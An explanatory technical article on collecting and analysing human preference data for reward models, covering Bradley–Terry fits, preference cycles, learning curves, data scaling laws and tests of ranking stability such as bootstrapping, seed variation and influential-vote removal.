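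Another option is the "maximal lotteries" rule, which picks a random mixture of responses that no other response beats on average. With one label per person, it achieves the best possible factor, which is 2.07 when β = 4. The standard fit has a weaker proven guarantee, the square of that factor, or 4.3.

For a leaderboard, it may matter more that every large group likes at least one of the top models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations that produce identical pairwise results for six models. In one, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f and 40% rank them in reverse. In the other, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both cases the Bradley–Terry ranking starts with a, b, c, the three models that 40% of the first population like least. The paper's method for choosing a representative top k needs roughly k comparisons per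 person, up to logarithmic factors, and assumes that each person has a fixed ranking.

One label per comparison is enough if the goal is only to predict the next person's choice, but maximising average benefit requires repeated labels or an assumption such as symmetry.

### What the fit converges to when no score is right

Differences between people can also produce preferences that no single set of scores describes. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, and everyone chooses according to their own ranking. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three.

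Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model, meaning the one with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The average weights each pair by how often people compare it. In the example, if people compare all three pairs equally often, the closest model gives all three responses the same score. The scores stabilise as data accumulate, but the order never does, because chance alone decides which response is slightly ahead.

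If people compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A finishes 0.27 ahead of B, with C halfway between. If they compare B with C twice as often instead, B comes first and C last. Both rankings are stable, but they depend on how often each pair is compared. Active selection changes those frequencies, so it can change the final ranking when preferences contain cycles.

In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no Bradley–Terry model fitted them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. They trained networks on both versions and measured the error in the scores, relative to that closest model, and the average error in the predicted chance of winning, in percentage points.

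| Comparisons | Score error, model right | Score error, model wrong | Probability error, model right | Probability error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The scores converged about equally well in both versions, so stable scores are no evidence that the model is right. The probability errors differed, and more data could not remove the difference. Comparing predicted with observed win rates on held-out pairs is therefore a better check.

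We can also look for cycles by counting circular triples like the one above. With coin-flip labels, a quarter of all triples are circular, so a few are no cause for concern when each pair has only one label. If a triple is still circular after many labels on each of its pairs, the cycle is probably real. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, ran this count on AI judges that ranked emergency patients and homeless households by urgency. As the lists grew, the rankings agreed better from run to run, while the measure of circularity levelled off. Llama had the fewest circular triples, but Qwen had the most repeatable rankings.

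### New prompts or repeated labels

When training a reward model on a fixed budget, labelling new prompts is usually more useful than repeating comparisons, because repeated labels on one pair all measure the same feature difference, while a new pair also adds coverage.

A simple calculation shows when repeats pay. Let v be the average p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single label. Let u be the variance of the difference between a pair's true win rate and the best prediction the reward model could make. With N labels in total and m on each pair, the error variance of an average over the dataset is

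(v + m × u) / N.

This is smallest at m = 1. Repeats pay only if a new pair has costs of its own, such as writing the prompt and generating the responses. If those cost as much as c labels, the best number of labels per pair is

m = √(c × v / u).

Suppose v = 0.2 and the reward model is typically 20 percentage points off, so u = 0.04. If language models write the responses cheaply and c is 0.1, the formula gives 0.7, which means one label per pair. If experts write them and c is 2, it gives about 3 labels per pair.

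There is little direct evidence on how often to repeat a comparison. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways to spend a labelling budget when training search engines, and found that labelling one relevant passage for each of many queries ranked the top results better than labelling up to four for fewer queries. This is only an analogy, because the extra labels were for different passages, not repeated labels of the same one.

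Repeated labels can still show how strong a preference is. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref to give larger score gaps to pairs on which the four annotators agreed more. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over the standard loss, and matched the standard result with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair had four labels, so labelling 70% of the pairs still takes 2.8 times as many labels as labelling every pair once. They did not test whether using the extra labels on new prompts would have helped more.

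A reasonable plan for 20,000 labels is to use 18,000 on new pairs, labelling each pair once and spreading the pairs across as many annotators as possible. The other 2,000 can go to 500 randomly chosen pairs, with two people judging each pair twice, a few days apart, and ties allowed. Single labels are enough if annotators disagree with each other only slightly more often than they contradict their own earlier judgments. If they disagree with each other much more often, we have to decide what the reward model should estimate before collecting more data. Estimating average utility would mean moving some of the labels from new pairs to repeats.

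The dataset should record who gave each label. Jha could not compare groups of annotators in two other well-known datasets, because PRISM has only one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators.

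## Reading learning curves from trained reward models

For the same labelling budget, new pairs usually improve a reward model more than repeated labels do, but each new pair helps less than the one before. Theoretical error rates for deep networks are too pessimistic to show how quickly the improvement shrinks, so researchers have to measure it. They train the same reward model on larger and larger datasets and plot a learning curve, which shows the model's quality against the number of comparisons.

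"Quality" can mean accuracy on held-out human choices, the score on a public benchmark, or how good the reward model's chosen responses are. A model's accuracy on held-out choices can stop improving while the responses it picks continue to get better.

### Early measurements

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, ten times the data would add about 3.7 points.

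Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected about 140,000 comparisons of chat replies. Reward model accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though some other datasets, including summaries, gave less regular curves. Each curve came from a single training run in which the model saw every comparison once at a fixed learning rate, so its progress through training also showed the effect of dataset size.

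Human labels are too expensive for large experiments of this kind, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the proxies needed more data rather than more training steps. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't get past this point with far fewer comparisons. Other experiments at OpenAI had suggested that they would, so the 2,000 figure may be specific to this setup.

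The gain per doubling also depends on the dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets and found the largest average gain with PKU-SafeRLHF, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling depending on the model. Larger models gained less from each doubling. On the RewardBench test, extra data often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced higher scores on that test than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

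### The √(log M) law

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain in reward grows as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 Arena prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then picked the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, from a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, and the gold model scored its choices. A proxy's quality was its highest average gain at any N. Using the highest gain matters because a large N can make the result worse by finding responses that the proxy overrates.

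The curve a + b√(log M) fits the results in ten settings with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The settings included noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and an approximation of reinforcement learning that uses the scores to reweight the responses instead of picking one.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They don't rule out log M, which fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

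Whether the curve follows √(log M) or log M hardly matters for planning. If both curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, going from 300,000 to 3 million would add 30% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 under √(log M), and 37% under log M.

### The selection argument

The formula comes from treating the problem as one of picking the best item from a limited collection:

1. Suppose the rewards of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of them would suit a given prompt.
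2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. We know nothing about the others, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The best we can do is therefore to pick the best of about 2pM responses.
4. By the same rule as for the largest of many errors, the highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

To see why the last step holds, measure rewards from their mean and take any positive number t. The exponential of t times the highest reward can't exceed the sum of the exponentials for all m rewards, and that sum averages m × e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t, the highest reward is on average at most (ln m)/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln m). The exact version for preference data is

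gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Growth is slow because very good responses are rare. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages only 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable design gets close to this limit. The design compares every pair among about √(2M) responses once, which reveals their full order if the labels are noiseless. The policy then picks the best of the roughly p√(2M) responses that suit the prompt. Taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so for large M the gain is at least about 71% of the limit. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins loses a little reward, but this loss disappears as M grows.

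However, the theorem doesn't quite describe the experiment, because it limits the choice to responses that appear in the comparisons, and none of the responses to the 128 test prompts did. Taken literally, it would imply no gain. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well the data generalise between prompts. That makes the shape of the curve plausible, but the evidence for the formula is its fit to the experimental results.

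The design also increases the number of prompts and training steps as the dataset grows, from two prompts and one step to 1,000 prompts and 500 steps. Some of the improvement at the low end may therefore come from the extra steps. Gao and colleagues ruled this out by using repeated passes, but only for their own models. A typical preference dataset also has one or two pairs per prompt instead of 300, so a reward model trained on it might well improve faster as the dataset grows. Nobody has yet tested the formula on human choices.

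### What ten times the data buys

| Comparisons | √(ln M) | Rise over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 12%. The reward gain rises by the same 12% only if the constant a in the fitted curve is zero. If the gain were zero at 600 comparisons, a would be negative and the same step would raise the gain by 71%. The theoretical limit can also rise by more than 12%, depending on p. If one response in a thousand suits a given prompt, the limit rises by 32%.

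The absolute gains are easier to use. The three steps in the table add 0.41, 0.36 and 0.32 times b, so each tenfold increase adds slightly less than the last. Each also needs ten times as many new comparisons as the one before. Someone who has measured the gain from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons can expect about 88% as much from the next 90,000.

### How hard to optimise against the reward model

More data also allows more optimisation. The usual measure of optimisation pressure is K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. For best-of-N,

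K = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

A policy can't gain more than σ√(2K), however good its reward model. Combining this with the limit from the data gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and in practice it often lowers the true reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow only as fast as log(pM). With ten times the data, K can then increase by ln 10, or about 2.3.

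We don't know p, so we have to measure the starting value. If the best results with 10,000 comparisons come at N = 64, where K is 3.2, then with 100,000 comparisons K at the peak could rise to 5.5, which corresponds to best-of-650. This is a starting point for a search, because Aouad and colleagues report how the peak gain grows with M but not whether K at the peak grows as predicted.

### Curated and uncurated pairs

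Every label in those experiments came from one consistent judge, whereas large public collections mix sources with different standards. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from such sources and kept 26 million after curation. People checked a small part by hand, language models labelled more using similar human-checked examples as a guide, and reward models trained on the results filtered the rest.

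In tests on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the model trained on the small starting set, but scores kept rising as curated pairs were added. With about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the full set, a model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average score over six benchmarks than the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

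Building such a model may take more than 290,000 labels, because the figure comes from an early point in a training run on the full set, and curating those pairs required human work and models trained with other data. Still, the result shows that a count of pairs is of little use without some measure of label quality.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of checking labels, starting from a model that scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and other tools. Each method used a different sample of pairs, and models trained on those samples before curation differed by up to 0.6 points. The rise to 71.4 could therefore be chance, but the rise to 74.2 is much too large for that.

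Adding some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the final model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

Developers still train reward models on much smaller sets. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of which came from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets.

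### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange as free comparisons. They paired answers to the same question, counted the one with more net votes as preferred, and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs. The effect of more data depended on what they tested:

| Test | Effect of more pairs |
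|---|---|
| Spotting answers with planted errors or off-topic content | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Picking correct answers in maths, code and other subjects | Loss fell on all tests for the 72B model, on some for the 7B model and on none for the 1.5B model |
| Matching the preferences of people or an AI judge | Loss soon levelled off, and sometimes rose |

Writing style partly explains the last row. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second kept rising, so the model was learning to rely less on length. This improvement lowered its scores on the preference tests because many of the people and AI judges behind them favour longer or more heavily formatted answers.

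When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of these tests, but adding more data still did not improve results. They suspect that forum votes conflict with the test preferences in other ways, but leave the question open.

The amount of data the model seemed to need also varied by benchmark. When it picked the best of 256 responses, results peaked at 0.6 million pairs on Alpaca Eval, where an AI judge tends to favour long answers. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results improved up to 10 million pairs.

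### Why a curve can be flat before the ranking settles

Noise in the test labels is the most common reason. If people agree with each other on a share q of pairs, the accuracy of a perfect reward model on single human choices lies somewhere between

q and ½ + ½√(2q − 1).

The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would put the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 73% and 84%. It would be 84% if all pairs were equally contentious, and 73% if people were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

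Near its ceiling, accuracy barely rises even when the rankings improve. In the earlier calculation for a linear model with 4,096 features, going from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 11% to 4%. Under the same assumptions, accuracy on single human choices rises only from 75.4% to 77.4%. The remaining errors are mostly near-ties, where the human choice is close to a coin toss. With 2,000 test pairs, accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so this curve would look flat.

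Noise in the training labels can make a learning curve rise too slowly to notice. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. If people prefer one response to another 90% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers this to 66% in the training data, which shrinks the score gap from 2.2 to 0.7. With enough comparisons, a model can still learn the right order, but for evenly matched responses it needs about six times as many.

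Duplicated content may also flatten a learning curve. Gao and colleagues' extra passes over the data repeated it exactly and added nothing. Near-copies of the same prompts, and pairs whose responses differ in the same ways, probably add little. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), reward models trained on a selected 10% of the pairs did better than models trained on the full set in over two thirds of cases. A curve drawn from random subsets of a repetitive dataset flattens early, although new kinds of pairs might still change the ranking.

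The base model can also limit how much a reward model learns from more comparisons. On the same 15 million pairs, the smallest WorldPM model learned nothing measurable about which answers were correct, while the largest was still improving. Conversely, a model may need few comparisons because it already has the relevant knowledge. The judge in *CDRRM* (2026), which works from written criteria for each prompt, improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. The paper attributes this early plateau to the criteria making the task simpler.

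We can test each explanation separately. For label noise, we can collect several more labels on each test pair and score the models against the majority. For duplication, we can replace part of the training set with the same number of pairs on new kinds of prompt. For the base model, we can train a larger model on the same pairs. If any of these changes makes the curve rise again, the flat part didn't mean that the ranking had settled.

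### Fitting a curve to your own data

1. Set aside a fixed test set that shares no prompts with the training data, and put several labels on at least part of it.
2. Draw training subsets that double in size, such as 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons. Sample whole prompts, keep the mix of sources the same, and repeat each size with at least three random draws.
3. Train every model from the same starting point, and check that the small runs have had enough steps. Don't read the curve off one run with a falling learning rate, because the learning rate would then affect its shape.
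4. Record the test loss as well as accuracy, since loss also reflects the size of the score gaps. If a trusted judge is available, record the quality of best-of-N choices too.
5. Fit the curve without the largest size and see how well it predicts that point. Then refit with all the points.

For accuracy or loss, a common choice is a curve with a ceiling or floor. For accuracy it is

accuracy = A − B × n^(−c),

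where A is the level that the curve approaches. For best-of-N gains, a + b√(log n) has one parameter fewer.

Suppose accuracy at the four sizes is 66.0%, 68.0%, 69.4% and 70.4%. The gains from doubling are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 points, so each is about 0.7 times the one before. If this continues, the remaining gains add up to 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or 2.3 points, and accuracy levels off at A = 72.7%. The obvious alternative is to fit a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of n.

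| Comparisons | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line in log n |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 71.1% | 72.1% |
| 160,000 | 71.6% | 73.6% |
| 640,000 | 72.2% | 76.5% |

The two predictions differ by one point after one more doubling and by more than four points after four doublings. The ceiling is uncertain. If the last measurement were 70.9% instead of 70.4%, the gains would be 2.0, 1.4 and 1.5, with no clear sign of a ceiling. An error of that size is quite likely. If two models disagree on 15% of 5,000 test pairs, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.55 points. Reducing this to 0.2 points takes about 37,500 test pairs, so for small datasets the test loss is usually a better guide.

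*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes a similar problem with curves of reward against compute in reinforcement learning, where fitting the plateau requires runs long enough to reach it. It is therefore safer to extrapolate by one or two doublings, collect that data, and fit the curve again.

A learning curve can also show how many comparisons a better training method saves. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, their strength-based loss needed only 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match the standard loss trained on the full dataset. In the summarisation data, doubling the number of comparisons adds only 1.1 points, so a method that adds the same amount helps as much as collecting twice as many comparisons.

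A learning curve that fits the data well can still fail to predict a sudden change. The training loss of the 72B WorldPM model dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs, and nothing in the smooth curve before then would have predicted it.

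## Testing whether the ranking has stabilised

A flat learning curve shows that average quality has stopped improving, but the ranking could still change with another sample of labels or another training run. Five tests check for this directly. Each varies something different, so a ranking can pass one test and fail another.

### Resampling the comparisons

The bootstrap estimates how much a ranking depends on which comparisons we happened to collect:

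1. Draw n comparisons at random from the n in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Refit the scores and record every item's score and rank.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of an item's scores and ranks are its intervals.

If people preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is 0.41, with an interval from about 0 to 0.8, and A leads in about 97% of resamples. Recording an interval for the gap is better than checking whether the intervals for A and B overlap. When two scores are independent and equally precise, the interval for the gap excludes zero once the gap reaches 2.8 standard errors of one score, but the separate intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9.

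Resampling individual comparisons gives intervals that are too narrow when labels come in groups. If 50 annotators made 20 choices each, and choices by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what independent choices would give, so the intervals should be 1.7 times as wide. We instead resample annotators and keep all the comparisons of each one drawn. The same applies to prompts when each prompt has many pairs. If both kinds of grouping are present, a simple approach is to resample each way and use the wider interval.

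If an item has lost only once, 37% of resamples omit that loss and give the item an infinite score, but its rank is still usable. Each refit should use maximum likelihood rather than Elo, because Elo scores depend on the order of the data, which would add noise.

Retraining a reward model on 1,000 bootstrap resamples is rarely practical. Instead, we can refit only the last layer on fixed features, which understates the variation, or retrain the whole model on about ten resamples. Both methods measure only sampling error. If all the annotators favour longer answers, every resample will contain that preference, and the bootstrap won't reveal it.

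### Comparing two halves

The second test fits one model to each half of the data and compares their rankings. The halves should have no annotators or prompts in common. Because each model has only half the labels, the correlation r between the two rankings understates the stability of the full dataset. If the errors in the halves are independent, the correlation between two full-sized datasets would be about

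2r / (1 + r),

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. A correlation of 0.80 between halves becomes 0.89. The two groups of experts who ranked paintings for Zhao and colleagues had a correlation of 0.836, which suggests about 0.91 for two full panels. One random split can be lucky or unlucky, so it is worth averaging over ten or more.

Splitting the data in half by annotator takes far fewer fits than the bootstrap and shows directly whether different annotators would produce the same ranking, but it doesn't detect errors that both halves share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure the result. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its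 starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap understates the problem, because the two reward models shared the same pre-training.

### Retraining with other seeds and base models

The third test keeps the comparisons fixed and changes the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues gave the first clear evidence of how much this can matter. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one as a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons for each set of 25.

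| Parameters | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% |

The models in each group have almost the same accuracy. But when two models with different pre-training seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Models that shared a pre-training seed also gave each other's choices scores that were too high. Models with a different pre-training seed scored the same choices clearly lower, and this difference remained in larger models.

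Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the disagreement. Most developers cannot pre-train a language model five times, but they can start from two or three different public ones.

Later studies compared base models directly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten public reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", and models built on Llama to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference was already present in the language models they started from. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on.

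In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan scored the RewardBench test with an ensemble of ten reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so pairs. On a 20-point scale, the standard deviation of a response's score across the ten models was typically about 2. Part of this spread comes from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, which cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. The gap between the accepted and rejected responses had a typical standard deviation of 1.2 for ordinary chat, 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for reasoning. Because a model's stability can vary this much by kind of prompt, a test of stability should report each kind separately.

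These ten "models" were output layers on one shared, frozen network, so the figures leave out any disagreement that comes from different features. However, the output layers were trained only briefly and at a low learning rate, so each weight could move by only about 0.01. Random starting weights are often larger than that, so some of the disagreement may be left over from them.

Five retrainings is a sensible minimum. In simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, a policy that accounted for the variance between models did worse than one that ignored it when the variance was estimated from only three models, but better when it was estimated from five.

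### Whether more comparisons reduce the disagreement

More comparisons reduce the variation in rankings that comes from noisy labels. They do much less for responses unlike those in the training pairs, where the ranking depends on the model's starting weights and features. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings for both, and repeated this with different sources and amounts of data. They describe the difference between the two families as "surprisingly durable". Single words are an extreme case of responses unlike the training pairs, since few preference datasets contain one-word answers. For ordinary responses, new kinds of pairs should help more than extra pairs of the same kind.

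Averaging several reward models can also help. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust than single models, especially when the members had different pre-training seeds. But all the members sometimes made the same mistake, such as overrating long summaries, and averaging can't correct that.

### Searching for influential votes

The fourth test is to look for the few comparisons whose removal would change the ranking most, rather than removing comparisons at random as resampling does. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed this method in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* and showed that removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the conclusions of some well-known economic studies, even when the standard errors were small.

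Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted it to Bradley–Terry scores. Trying every small subset is impossible, so they use an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and list every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside.
2. Start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. For every vote in the dataset, estimate how much removing it would change the gap between those two models. This depends on how surprising the result was and how strongly the vote bears on the gap.
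4. Remove the most influential votes, up to a chosen share of the data, and refit.
5. If the order has reversed, stop. Otherwise go on to the next pair.

The method takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. It includes a refit, so any reversal it finds is real, but it can miss reversals when several votes matter only in combination. A linear reward model is also a logistic regression, so the same method works for its weights.

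The table shows how many comparisons Huang and colleagues had to remove to change first place.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
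| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The Arena votes come from a public release, not the live leaderboard. Removing two of them swapped the first- and second-placed models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. GPT-5.1 rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times.

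Only the MT-bench and tennis rankings stayed stable when Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the comparisons. They suggest that MT-bench was stable because experts judged the answers to its 80 carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, with GPT-4 well ahead. The tennis result is less reassuring than its percentage makes it seem, because six matches could easily go the other way by chance.

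The two-vote result is less alarming than it sounds because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, first place changed in 23 of 100 trials. That implies the two models were only about 0.07 standard errors apart, so a confidence interval would have shown the tie.

Huang and colleagues got results that are harder to dismiss when they repeated the search with ranks based on bootstrap intervals, where models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Removing 29 Arena votes, or 0.05%, was enough to add a model to those sharing first place. WebDev Arena had a single leader by this measure, and 160 votes, or 1.5%, had to be removed for models to share first place.

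### Why narrow intervals don't prevent this

Suppose A beats B in 50.25% of a million comparisons. The standard error of the win rate is 0.05 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 50.15% to 50.35% and A's lead is statistically significant. But A has only 5,000 more wins than B, so removing 5,000 of A's wins, or 0.5% of the data, would produce a tie.

If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, removing enough of A's wins to make up a share 2p − 1 of all those comparisons ties A and B. This share depends on the size of A's lead, not on the number of comparisons, so more data narrows the confidence interval without making the ranking any harder to overturn in this way.

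Intervals and data-dropping therefore measure different risks. An interval is reliable only if the votes are a random sample from the population we care about. Data-dropping shows how much a small departure from that assumption could change the ranking, for instance if 0.5% of votes came from careless users or from one company's staff. For a lead as small as A's, it may be best to report a tie even though the interval excludes zero.

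The influential votes are worth reading, but their influence alone is not a reason to delete them. The search selects votes by their effect on the ranking, so deleting them would let the analyst choose the winner. Any rule for excluding votes should ignore which response won.

### Comparing the best-of-N choices

The last test compares the responses that the fitted models rank highest. We generate N responses to each of several hundred new prompts and record which one each model from the earlier tests scores highest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) generated each pool of responses once and reused it for every method, training seed and labelling budget, so differences in the results could not come from differences in the pools.

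The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same response, but it can exaggerate how much their rankings differ. If two models' scores are roughly normal and have a correlation of 0.9, the models order only 14% of pairs differently but choose different best-of-16 responses about 40% of the time. Several of the 16 responses are often nearly as good as the best, so a small error can change which one comes first. Choices differ half the time when the models disagree on about 18% of pairs, which is close to what Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw when they retrained one small reward model. So the disagreement Eisenstein and colleagues found doesn't require very different rankings.

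It is therefore more useful to measure how good the chosen responses are. People or a separate judge need to rate them, because each model gives its own choice the highest score. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* divides the difference between two methods by the baseline's gain over a random choice. Suppose a random response rates 0 on average, the baseline model's choices rate 1.30 and the second model's rate 1.34. The improvement is then 0.04/1.30, or 3%, which is small even if the two models often choose different responses.

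When two models do differ in quality, a few well-chosen labels can show which is better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the pairs of responses on which two models' score gaps differ most. It ranks ten public reward models using only 450 judgements from an AI judge, and the ranking differs substantially from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge on 25% of its pairs, and did much worse than on the standard benchmark. The 25% isn't an estimate of ordinary accuracy, because the method picks the pairs on which models disagree most.

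Best-of-N choices show whether the remaining instability matters in practice, but only for the current language model's responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less as policy training went on, so the test is worth repeating on the trained policy's responses.

### Why repeated checking overstates stability

Running these tests after every batch and stopping at the first good result makes a false result more likely, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. If two responses are equally good and we test for a difference at the 5% level, the chance of finding a false leader is 5% with one check, 14% with five evenly spaced checks and 19% with ten. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times. Ordinary 95% rank intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51%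 of runs.

Successive rankings also look alike because they share most of their data. Adding 10% more comparisons typically moves a fitted gap by only 0.3 of its standard error, so a high correlation between successive rankings may only reflect how little data was added. Doubling the data typically moves the gap by 0.7 of its standard error, so comparing the rankings before and after doubling is a stricter test.

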